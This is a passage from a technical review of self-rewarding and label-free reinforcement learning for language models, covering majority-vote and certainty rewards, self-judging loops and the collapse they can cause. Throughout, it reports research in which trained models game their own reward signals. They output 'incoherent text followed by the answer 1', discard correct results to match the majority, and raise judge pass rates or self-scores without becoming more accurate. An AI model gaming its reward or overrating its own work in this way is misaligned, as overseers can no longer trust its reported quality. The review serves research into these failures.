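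Because of the factor $1/\sqrt n$, using four times as many prompts per round halves the bound. The starting model appears in $F_T$, which shrinks with every round because a more confident policy is easier to sharpen further. Each round raises the probability of top answers, so the next round's samples include them more often and give a clearer signal. With 10,000 prompts per round and $c=0.01$, $F_T$ shrinks by a factor of about 3.3 per round. The paper also proves that a single round can fail badly, with a failure rate of at least about $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$ in the hardest cases. It presents repeated rounds as the way to overcome a poor start.

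However, even infinitely many rounds can at most halve this bound. Since $c$ is the lowest confidence in any round, including the start, $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$, so the fading term $F_T$ is never larger than the constant term $S$. A low-confidence starting model also lowers $c$, and that effect does not fade. Under the condition on $\beta$, 10,000 prompts would give a $\beta$ of around 0.01. An ideal round would then raise probabilities to about the 101st power, which makes strong concentration after very few rounds unsurprising.

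The theorem concerns confidence, and its bound has no term for correctness. In the example with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the process succeeds by this standard when it puts nearly all the probability on the first answer, even if the second is correct. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* describes its result as a safeguard against collapse, but a policy that gives one answer nearly all its probability has collapsed in the sense used here. The paper says the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". It explains why a loop might stabilize, but whether it stabilizes on good answers depends on the starting model's ranking.

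The theorem also does not cover the 2024 procedure, in which the model reads a judging prompt and writes a score. Huang and colleagues note that such scores fit their general definition of a self-reward but did not test them.

### How a judging prompt can add information

The update derived above works for any reward. Suppose a judge gives the second of the three answers one point more than the others. With $\beta=1$, that answer's weight grows from 0.30 to $0.30\times e$, or about 0.82, and after rescaling the three probabilities are 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13. This moves the correct answer from second place to first, which sharpening by log-probability could not do at any strength.

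A model's own label can add information even though the judge runs on the same weights as the writer, because writing an answer and assessing one use those weights differently. A model asked how to stop a nosebleed may write "tilt the head back" because the phrase is common. When asked whether tilting the head back is safe, it may draw on text about blood running down the throat.

Song and colleagues measure how much a model's own judgments help with the generation-verification gap, the gain in average quality from filtering the model's answers by its own scores. They compute the gap before any training, so it doesn't include side effects of fine-tuning, such as learning the answer format.

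They sampled 128 answers per question from base models and had each model check its own answers in several ways. In one check, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In another, the model wrote a short justification and then a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 10. The last was a knockout tournament in which the model compared answers in pairs. The table shows the gap in percentage points for some of the models on GSM8K.

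| Model | Accuracy before filtering | Probability of "Correct" | Verdict after reasoning | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | +7.4 | +4.1 | +3.6 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | −5.6 | +1.8 | +3.2 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | +4.8 | +3.6 | +6.4 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 71.7% | +6.8 | +3.3 | −0.4 |

Most of the larger models could improve their answers by filtering them, but only by single-digit amounts. The effect depended heavily on the prompt. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, filtering by its probability of "Correct" lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, while filtering by a verdict given after reasoning raised it by 1.8. Different checks also captured different information. For Qwen-2 1.5B, two of the checks gave gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 points separately, and keeping only answers that passed both gave a gap of 7.7.

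Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves this way, though their results are mixed. Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.4 points when it kept its highest-scoring answers to each question, but lost 6.6 when it applied one fixed cutoff to all questions. The trend was clearer in the relative gap, which divides the improvement by the room left for it, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. For some methods of checking answers, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining.

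Only a few of the largest models benefited from checking their own answers to 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, even though a completed sudoku is much easier to check than to produce. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles and had a gap of 17 points, but the 7B version had no gap, and Llama-3 70B did slightly worse after filtering. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many worked checks of mathematics during pretraining but few of sudoku.

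### The gap shrinks when a model trains on it

When Song and colleagues trained four Qwen-1.5 models on answers that passed the models' own checks, the gap on GSM8K fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It did not last longer in larger models. Some of the first-round improvement in the two smaller models came from following the required answer format, which the gap does not include.

Training also narrowed the range of answers. The model became more likely to produce a correct answer within a few attempts, but less likely to produce one within many. This decline did not occur when the researchers filtered the answers with the true solutions instead, but it did when Qwen-1.5 72B checked the 7B model's answers, so a stronger judge was not enough to prevent it. The researchers attribute the decline to questions on which the judge accepts a wrong answer and training then concentrates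 on it, as in the less favourable rows of the earlier table.

Later experiments gave similar results for self-checking. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that training without true labels mainly makes models more confident in solutions they could already find. On logic puzzles, adding a final round with true labels gave the largest gains, even after several rounds of self-checking. Self-checking fell further short on open-ended reasoning, where models struggled to tell plausible but flawed solutions from correct ones. He et al. are more optimistic about self-verification on structured problems. It kept improving their model without the rise and fall seen with confidence rewards, though they call this evidence preliminary.

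A gap could last longer if judging improved alongside writing, as the original self-rewarding loop intended. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to solve problems does not by itself make it better at checking its solutions, even on the same task. Training it only to check solutions did make it better at solving problems. The standard loop trains on answers, so it relies on the weaker transfer, from solving to checking.

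### Can a model check facts it cannot recall?

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Song and colleagues found almost no gap. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% correctly, and filtering added 0.3 points. They had predicted this, reasoning that checking should add little because a model has either learned a fact or not.

Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer. Further training on the same facts usually closed this gap, but training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the ability to produce an answer faded faster than the ability to recognise it.

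The same pattern appears in a large commercial model. When asked for the scores of basketball games from 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If these verdicts are independent, then given one correct and one incorrect score, it would accept only the correct one 70% of the time and only the incorrect one 2.4% of the time, and the rest would be ties.

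These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge answers it had written. A model is more likely to judge a wrong answer correct if it wrote that answer. Davidson and colleagues did not test self-improvement training, so it is uncertain how much of the factual gap such training could use.

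They also found that after training on a changed answer to a fact, models began to write the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. This could directly affect a self-rewarding loop. Suppose a policy had learned to recommend tilting the head back for a nosebleed, and later training taught it to recommend leaning forward. It might give the right advice but approve both answers when judging, in which case tone or length could decide which one won.

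### Two reward signals in one model

A model trained with DPO contains another possible judge. DPO's mathematics treats the policy itself as a reward model, with an implied reward of

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers. The implied reward is higher for the answer whose probability has risen by the larger factor relative to the reference model, which may not be the more likely answer. If one answer has gone from 60% to 50% and another from 15% to 30%, the first is still more likely, but the second has the higher implied reward. A prompted judgment can differ from both of these rankings.

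*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the prompted judge and the implied reward disagreed. The researchers ran three rounds of the standard self-rewarding loop on Mistral-7B, sampling 4,000 prompts per round. After each round, they used both signals to pick the winner of each pair, for the pairs the model had just trained on and for newly generated ones.

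| Model after | Disagreement on pairs just used for training | Disagreement on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| Round 2 | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| Round 3 | 48.3% | 52.5% |

Two sets of random labels would disagree half the time. On the training pairs, DPO has just fitted the implied reward to labels from the previous version of the judge, so disagreement there mostly means that the current judge labels the pairs differently. Zhou and colleagues consider two explanations: the judge has improved and would now correct its old labels, or it was never reliable.

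The second seems more likely for this model. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, the prompted judge was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A judge that guesses disagrees with any other signal about half the time, however accurate that signal is. The figures in the table therefore do not show that the model had two different, well-founded preference signals. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, a stronger starting model, the judge was right about 60% of the time.

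Still, on pairs where the two signals picked the same winner, their choice was more accurate than either signal alone. We would expect this if both are somewhat better than chance and make partly different mistakes. For example, if one is right 60% of the time and the other 70%, with independent errors, they agree on 54% of pairs and are right on 78% of those. Zhou and colleagues use agreement both to select pairs and as an additional training objective. The benefit depends on the errors staying different, because the signals will also agree when they make the same mistake.

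## How does rewarding the majority answer reinforce a confident mistake?

Label-free reinforcement learning also often relies on agreement among a model's repeated answers to one question. In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, a program compares each sampled answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Label-free methods replace the key with a signal computed from the model's own output. The *majority reward* gives 1 to every sample that matches the most frequent answer in its group, while other methods reward the model's certainty.

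Many of these methods train with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each answer gets an *advantage*

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Votes can also supply the labels for DPO, a combination that *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses.

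### Early gains from TTRL

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a benchmark's questions without the answers, then tested them on the same questions. Each model wrote 64 answers to each question. They used the most frequent answer as the label and trained the model on 32 of the 64. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. A few scores fell. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and a Mistral model went from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

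On MATH-500, the method performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning with the true answers to the same questions, even though many of its labels were wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call the explanation a "lucky hit". A wrong answer should get a reward of 0, and it does as long as it differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong.

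Suppose the leading wrong answer accounts for 17% of the samples and the correct answer for 3%. The majority reward is wrong for those 20% and right for the other 80%, which are scattered wrong answers. But it still trains the policy towards the leading wrong answer, and as that answer becomes more common, fewer scattered answers remain to be scored correctly. If all the samples agree on it, every reward is wrong. This happened only to a limited extent on AIME 2024, where reward accuracy stayed above 75% throughout training.

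### Longer training and collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this reward, using large training sets, and tested it on separate competition problems. With 12,000 MATH problems or 919 past AIME problems, training with majority answers roughly matched the peak accuracy of training with true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the level that true answers eventually gave, and then fell sharply.

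The majority reward jumped as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the policy responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1. Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single prompt, majority training drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. A model can therefore settle on a different wrong answer to each question, but a simpler way to make its samples agree is to give the same answer, such as "1", to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a case in which training had taught Qwen2.5-3B to discard a correct result. After 846 training steps on science problems, the model was asked how much sucrose a solution needed. It correctly worked out 68.4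 grams but gave 0 as its final answer, and it earned the full reward because all its other samples also ended in 0.

Shafayat et al. saw no such collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, which helps reconcile their results with TTRL. By the end, the policy gave a single answer to nearly every problem, so the advantages vanished and learning stopped. They suggest that a large dataset keeps supplying new problems on which the samples disagree, so a habit that makes the samples agree on every problem continues to earn reward. He et al. also found that small datasets prevent collapse.

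Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies on DAPO. A validation set with true answers, 1% of the data, was enough to show when to stop training. Training on the easiest third of the problems prevented collapse over three passes, even when they chose those problems by how strongly the samples agreed. They also took majority labels from the untrained model and kept them fixed. Those labels contained all of the model's original mistakes, but training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy. Wrong labels therefore caused the collapse only when they also changed with the policy.

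*Co-rewarding* (2025) found a similar contrast in three Qwen models trained on MATH. Majority-vote accuracy fell sharply under ordinary majority training but stayed stable when training also used rephrased questions.

### Three measures of reward bias

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan and colleagues introduce three measures of how a self-generated reward goes wrong:

$$\rho_{\text{noise}}=\frac1G\sum_i|r_i-r_i^*|,\qquad \rho_{\text{selfbias}}=1-\frac1G\sum_i|r_i-\tilde r_i|,\qquad \rho_{\text{symbias}}=\frac{FN}{FP}-\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

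The *reward noise* $\rho_{\text{noise}}$ is the average distance between the training reward $r_i$ and the answer-key reward $r_i^*$. The *coupling* $\rho_{\text{selfbias}}$ compares $r_i$ with $\tilde r_i$, the reward that would come from the policy's own samples alone, and equals 1 when the two are identical. The *skew* $\rho_{\text{symbias}}$ compares $FN$, the average amount by which rewards are too low, with $FP$, the average amount by which they are too high. If errors affected correct and incorrect answers equally often, $FN/FP$ would equal $p_t/(1-p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the share of correct samples. A negative skew indicates a bias toward over-reward.

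Suppose a policy answers "What is 17 × 24?" ten times. The correct answer is 408, but six samples say 398, so the majority reward reinforces the wrong answer. The *frequency reward* in the table is a softer alternative that sets each answer's reward to its share of the samples, which gives 398 a reward of 0.6.

| Answer | Samples | True reward | Majority reward | Advantage | Frequency reward | Advantage |
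|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 398 | 6 | 0 | 1 | +0.82 | 0.6 | +0.78 |
| 408 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1.22 | 0.3 | −0.89 |
| 418 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.22 | 0.1 | −2.00 |

The majority reward is off by a full point on nine of the ten samples, so its noise is 0.90. The frequency reward is off by 0.6 on each of six samples, 0.7 on each of three, and 0.1 on the last, so its noise is 0.58. The coupling is 1 for both rewards because the policy's own samples fully determine them.

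The lower noise of the frequency reward helps less than it seems to, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is also smaller. Training therefore reinforces 398 almost as strongly as before. The correct answer's advantage is less negative than it was, but still negative.

When the majority is wrong, the noise of the majority reward is the share of samples with the majority answer plus the share with the correct answer. If the wrong answer, 398, grows to nine of the ten samples and the correct answer, 408, shrinks to one, the noise reaches 1. When the majority is right, the noise is zero. The reward therefore works best on questions the policy already usually answers correctly and worst on its most confident mistakes.

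The skew is informative only over many questions. For this question alone, the majority reward has a skew of 0.50 − 0.43, or +0.07, even though over-rewards outnumber under-rewards by two to one. Adding a second question that the policy answers correctly all ten times leaves the errors unchanged but makes 13 of the 20 samples correct. If errors were unrelated to correctness, most of them would now be under-rewards, so the skew falls to 0.50 − 1.86, or −1.36.

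### Why over-reward does more harm

Tan and colleagues tested the effect of each property on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They generated 375,000 arithmetic problems, partly to ensure that the model had not seen the test questions in pretraining. They then added controlled amounts of error to the true rewards.

More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and beyond a certain level training collapsed. At the same noise level, over-reward did more harm than under-reward. Stronger coupling helped when the majority was right and hurt when it was wrong. Errors correlated with the policy's own answers did considerably more harm than the same amount of unrelated error.

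In another experiment, they trained with the majority reward but used the true answers to correct some of its errors. Final accuracy was 57.6% with no corrections and 74.8% when they corrected every under-reward. Correcting just 30% of the over-rewards raised it about as much, to 75.4%, and correcting all of them raised it to 96.0%.

The multiplication example suggests why. Correcting only the over-rewards gives the six samples with 398 a reward of 0. The correct samples still wrongly get 0, so all ten rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from this question. Across the dataset, the policy then learns only from questions where the majority is right, which seems to have been enough. Correcting only the under-rewards gives both 398 and 408 a reward of 1. The policy then trains toward both answers, but twice as many samples contain 398, the wrong one.

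### Judges and ensembles compared with true answers

The table shows average accuracy in percent for different sources of reward. The third column averages six competition-level tests after training on DAPO.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.5 | 30.7 | 25.7 |
| Prompted judge | 48.3 | 41.7 | 13.4 |
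| Frequency | 56.9 | 47.5 | 27.1 |
| Majority | 57.4 | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| Certainty | 60.4 | 50.3 | 33.7 |
| Ensemble | 71.5 | 63.9 | 37.5 |
| True answers | 93.2 | 70.2 | 38.9 |

The prompted judge is the closest to the original self-rewarding procedure, and it gave the worst results here. It roughly halved the model's accuracy on competition problems. Judging reduced the coupling between reward and policy overall, but the coupling could stay high on wrong answers, where it does the most harm. A judge can also accept a wrong answer because it is persuasive. Judge-based training did better on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, raising Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 48.7% to 52.8%. Training with the majority reward reached 54.1%, and training with true answers reached 56.4%.

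The ensemble method, RLER, trains several copies of the policy on different shares of the questions so that they diverge. All the copies answer each question, and the reward blends the majority vote with the frequency of each answer, with more weight on the vote when the copies are confident. RLER also uses fewer samples of the leading answer when confidence in it is low. Finally, it merges the copies into one model.

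On competition problems, two copies achieved 89% of the improvement that true answers gave. On arithmetic, four copies achieved 84% of it for Llama but only 58% for Qwen. Most of the benefit came from pooling the votes. For Qwen, an ordinary majority vote among the copies raised arithmetic accuracy from 57.4% to 67.6%, and the other parts of the method added 3.9 points. But the copies start from the same model, so they probably share many of its mistakes. On competition problems, the pooled vote was at most about 5 percentage points more accurate than the average copy, and this advantage shrank to 2 points by the end of training.

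### Can exploration rescue the correct answer?

Majority training also makes some correct answers disappear from the model's samples. Before training, the Qwen model solved 89.2% of the arithmetic problems at least once in 16 attempts, but after majority training it solved only 60.2%. Training with true answers instead raised the figure to 95.5%. A correct answer that no longer appears among the samples can't win a later vote. One possible remedy is *exploration*, here meaning any part of training that keeps probability spread over many answers.

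Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse how strong exploration has to be. They consider one question with $n$ possible answers, where the reward for answer $i$ is $p_i$, the probability that another sample agrees with it. Exploration pulls every probability toward $1/n$ with strength $c$. The policy keeps a score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities. In their model, the score of answer $i$ changes at the rate

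$$p_i\Big(p_i-\sum_j p_j^2\Big)+c\Big(\frac1n-p_i\Big)$$

The first term raises the scores of common answers, and the second raises those of rare ones. Suppose one answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally. If $M$ is above $1/n$, the two terms balance when

$$c=\frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

Because $M(1-M)$ is at most 1/4, no answer can stay ahead when $c$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$. Separately, an even spread is unstable when $c$ is below $1/n$. With ten possible answers, these thresholds are 0.28 and 0.10, and they divide the values of $c$ into three regimes.

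| Strength $c$ | Result with ten answers |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | The leading answer ends with 95% |
| 0.20 | The leading answer ends with 76% if it starts above 24%. Otherwise all ten end with 10% |
| 0.30 | All ten answers end with 10% |

The middle row applies when the other nine answers start equal. It also shows that prevention is easiest early in training, because more exploration is needed once an answer has a large lead.

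Hwang and Hwang prove that below the lower threshold, almost every policy settles on the answer that was most likely at the start. Suppose a wrong answer starts with a probability of 26% and the correct one with 25%. The correct answer would have to reach the same probability as the wrong one before overtaking it. But the rule treats answers with equal probabilities identically, so the two would then stay equal, and their order can never reverse. Sharpening by log-probability has the same limitation.

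Stronger exploration doesn't remove this limitation, because it also treats all answers alike. It can keep the correct answer common enough to appear among the samples, where a later check might find it, but it can't make that answer the most common one. Correcting a wrong majority requires information that distinguishes between the answers. For example, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and uses an outside tool to check answers and counteract this.

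The thresholds differ for other rewards. For the actual majority reward, with ten possible answers and groups of 16 samples, they are 0.36 and 0.77. One form of exploration is a bonus for rare answers, and how large it must be depends on where it enters the calculation. With groups of eight, the theory predicts that a bonus above 0.51 prevents collapse if it is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If it is added after the division, it has to be about 2.7 times as large.

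### The trade-off on MATH-500

Hwang and Hwang tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the model's most frequent answer was initially wrong for half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95% of its samples had the same answer, and excluded problems that were already close to this at the start. After 200 steps of majority training, 66% to 79% of the problems had collapsed, depending on the run. When a bonus of 0.6 was added before the division, fewer than 2% collapsed. Adding the same bonus after the division barely helped, and 62% to 77% collapsed.

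The bonus prevented collapse but lost most of the improvement in the single answer a user would normally see. The probability that a single answer was correct (pass@1) rose from 35.4% to 48.1% with majority training, but only to 36.5% with the bonus. The bonus did keep correct answers available for more problems. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts (pass@32) was 71.0% with the bonus and 56.1% without it.

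Those extra correct answers are useful only if something can pick them out. When a separate reward model chose the best of 32 answers, accuracy was 56.9% after majority training with the bonus and 52.6% after majority training without it. The model with no majority training did better than both, at 60.3%, though the test was designed to include many problems on which the majority was wrong.

### When wrong votes cancel out

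Hwang and Hwang's theory considers one question at a time, but a language model uses the same weights for every question. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that these shared weights are why majority training often works so well. In the TTRL experiments, majority training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. The vote could not have improved if training only made the leading answer to each question more likely.

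A training step adds up the gradients from a batch of prompts. Wilson and colleagues found that at practical batch sizes, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question. Wrong labels matter only if many of them push the weights in the same direction. Quadrupling the batch quadruples the part of the update that the prompts share, but only doubles the combined size of unrelated errors.

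In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, the expected update from majority labels pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, to within measurement error. In one batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 prompts had a wrong majority answer, but the update still improved the expected true reward on 82% of them. Wilson and colleagues then corrupted the true labels. The update kept its direction when they flipped 30% of the labels at random, but that direction was lost when they flipped the same share by a common rule that targeted long correct answers and short wrong ones.

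These results describe single updates, and training with true answers still gave better final results. Errors that are unrelated at first can also become related. Once a policy starts giving the answer 1 to many problems, the rewards for doing so all push it in the same direction. Batch size may have contributed to the collapse on DAPO, where Shafayat and colleagues used only 16 prompts per step. For Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal dominates only when a batch has more than about 40 or 50 prompts, although unrelated errors also partly cancel over successive steps.

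Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail on widely held misconceptions and on prompts that training revisits until errors build up. Arithmetic may be similar. A model that consistently misapplies the rule for remainders will make the same kind of mistake on thousands of problems. This might explain why training on majority answers fell so far short of training on true answers in the experiments by Tan and colleagues.

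### Rewarding certainty

Wilson and colleagues also found that rewards favouring the same kind of response on every prompt matched true answers less well than majority votes did. Rewarding confident answers is one example. A method called Intuitor measures the model's certainty about each token as

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal V|}\sum_{v\in\mathcal V}\log\big(|\mathcal V|\,p_v\big)$$

where $\mathcal V$ is the vocabulary and $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. The value is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the probability concentrates on fewer of them. The reward is the average over the response, so the method works even without a final answer to compare.

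Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, trained Qwen3-1.7B this way on MATH. Validation accuracy was 73.43% after 30 steps but zero after 80, while average certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5. They then tried two changes. One gave a reward of 1 to the two most certain responses out of eight and 0 to the rest. The other kept the original reward but discarded a random share of the responses. The table shows validation accuracy in percent, from one run of each variant.

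| Variant | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 | Step 115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the top two | 60.18 | 75.89 | 65.54 | 64.69 | 21.83 | 6.14 |
| Discard 10% | 59.68 | 73.11 | 45.78 | 15.67 | 7.14 | 0 |
| Discard 40% | 62.20 | 67.65 | 52.55 | 39.19 | 29.47 | 15.14 |

Rewarding the top two gave the best early result but did not prevent the collapse, and discarding responses only slowed it. The collapse seems to vary in severity between setups, since Intuitor's accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 62.7% in another comparison in the paper.

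Certainty can rise along with error. The first step of one problem was to find the proper divisors of 284, meaning those smaller than 284. An early version of the policy listed them correctly. A later version worked out that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 off its list, then checked the incomplete list several times. Its average certainty was 101.6, compared with 93.7 for the earlier, correct response.

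Lu and colleagues propose SIF, a remedy that compares responses at several levels of certainty instead of using one average. It sorts the tokens of each response from most to least certain and takes ten windows of 100 tokens along this ranking. A response beats another if it has the higher average certainty in at least eight windows, and it earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others. A few extremely certain passages are therefore not enough to earn a reward. The method excludes responses shorter than 550 tokens and skips prompts where every remaining response gets the same reward.

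Qwen3-1.7B averaged 39.18% on 12 benchmarks before training and 45.29% at the end of training with SIF. The best checkpoint from Intuitor averaged 43.46%. SIF also beat training with true answers on both Qwen models, but on Llama-3.2-3B it did worse than both true answers and the majority reward. However, SIF still rewards certainty and has no independent check on correctness. Training lasted only one pass through 7,420 problems, and by then SIF's average on Qwen3-1.7B had already fallen 1.3 points from its best checkpoint.

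## Can a model learn to satisfy its own judge without being right?

In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, training on a prompted judge's scores roughly halved a model's accuracy on competition problems. Such a judge's scores can depend on any feature of the text that usually accompanies good answers. For example, a policy asked for 17 × 24 might write that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 58, and the total is 398. The method and the addition are correct, but 17 × 4 is 68. A judge that doesn't redo that multiplication will probably accept the answer.

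A judge's pass rate, the share of answers it accepts, can be a fair measure of a policy's accuracy if the policy isn't being trained against that judge. For example, if the judge favors orderly working and correct answers usually have it, the pass rate will roughly follow accuracy. Training against the judge weakens that link because the policy learns whatever separates accepted answers from rejected ones, and orderly working may be easier to learn than correct arithmetic. The pass rate can then rise while accuracy stays the same.

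### Confidence and length

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and then compared every pair in both orders. Its judgments favoured words of obligation, such as "must" and "should", more than any other measured feature, and these words became much more common during training.

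The judge also favoured longer arguments, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for length. This removed the advantage of being longer than the other arguments in a group of eight, but it couldn't stop all eight from growing together, and the average length rose from 780 to 1,078 words. Answers also grew longer in the original self-rewarding runs by Yuan and colleagues.

The trained policy was more consistent on ambiguous moral scenarios, where reversing the order of the options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at choosing a fable's moral from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. A developer who measured judgment by consistency would have concluded that the training worked. The researchers ran each version only once and never trained against a fixed outside judge, so the new style may come from rewarding good arguments in general rather than from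 self-judging.

### Self-bias in repeated revision

Two studies from 2024 found a similar divergence without any training, by having models revise their own work. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, defined *self-bias* as the average amount by which a model overrates its own outputs:

$$\mathrm{Bias}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i\big)$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the score the model is expected to give output $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the true score. Translation scores ran from −25 to 0, where 0 meant no errors. In one example, GPT-4 and a human rater both gave GPT-4's first translation of a Yoruba sentence −11. After two revisions, GPT-4 gave its translation 0, but the human still gave it −11. Over ten rounds, the average bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4 and from 9.6 to 17.6 for Google's Gemini, based on one person's ratings of 50 outputs. Automatic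 fluency scores rose, but translation quality did not.

A revision replaced the previous version only if the model scored it higher. That rule would increase the bias even if the model's scoring errors were random, because an answer that gets too high a score by chance is more likely to be kept. Choosing the best of several answers, as a self-rewarding loop does, has the same effect. LLaMA2-7B's bias was 8.75 points for a single translation but 20.9 points when it picked the best of 32 by its own scores.

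*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 edit 23 college application essays over five rounds, using feedback from a second copy of itself. The second copy's scores rose well above those of human graders, whose scores fell in the last round. However, a third copy, which graded each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The problem was milder with GPT-4. These results suggested that a stronger judge, or one that reads each answer without the earlier conversation, might be fairly safe.

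Outside feedback was more reliable. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved their translations when Xu and colleagues gave them feedback from a system that had a reference translation. Newer models still depend on outside feedback. In *RefineBench* (2025), most models got slightly worse when they revised their answers unaided, and the best reached only 31.3%. With explicit feedback on what to fix, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 94.3% by the third round.

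### A self-judging loop on school mathematics

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) later added training and a more exact measure of the truth, running a short self-rewarding loop on GSM8K, where a program can check every final answer. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 questions per round. It judged each answer in a new prompt without a reference solution, then trained with DPO on pairs in which it had accepted one answer and rejected the other. Zhou used the true answers only to audit the results. The required answer format suppressed the policy's reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20% and left many mistakes for the judge to catch.

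After training, the judge accepted 93.8% of the policy's answers to the 1,319 test questions, up from 71.6%. Accuracy barely changed, going from 20.9% to 20.2%. These are averages over three runs.

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The pass rate is $at+(1-a)f$, so it overstates accuracy by

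$$(1-a)f-a(1-t)$$

This gap can never exceed $1-a$, the share of answers that are wrong. At 20.9% accuracy, the limit is 79.1 percentage points, and Zhou measured a gap of 73.5. In a run where the model could reason at length and started at 83.6% accuracy, the limit was 16.4 points and the gap was 8.6. The gap in the main experiment was already 51 points before training, so training enlarged an existing weakness in the judge.

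The judge favoured correct answers at first. Before training, it accepted 96% of them and 65% of wrong ones. But correct answers were rare, so pairing accepted with rejected answers at random would have put two wrong answers in about 70% of the pairs. Training on such a pair teaches the policy what the judge accepts, but little about how to solve the problem.

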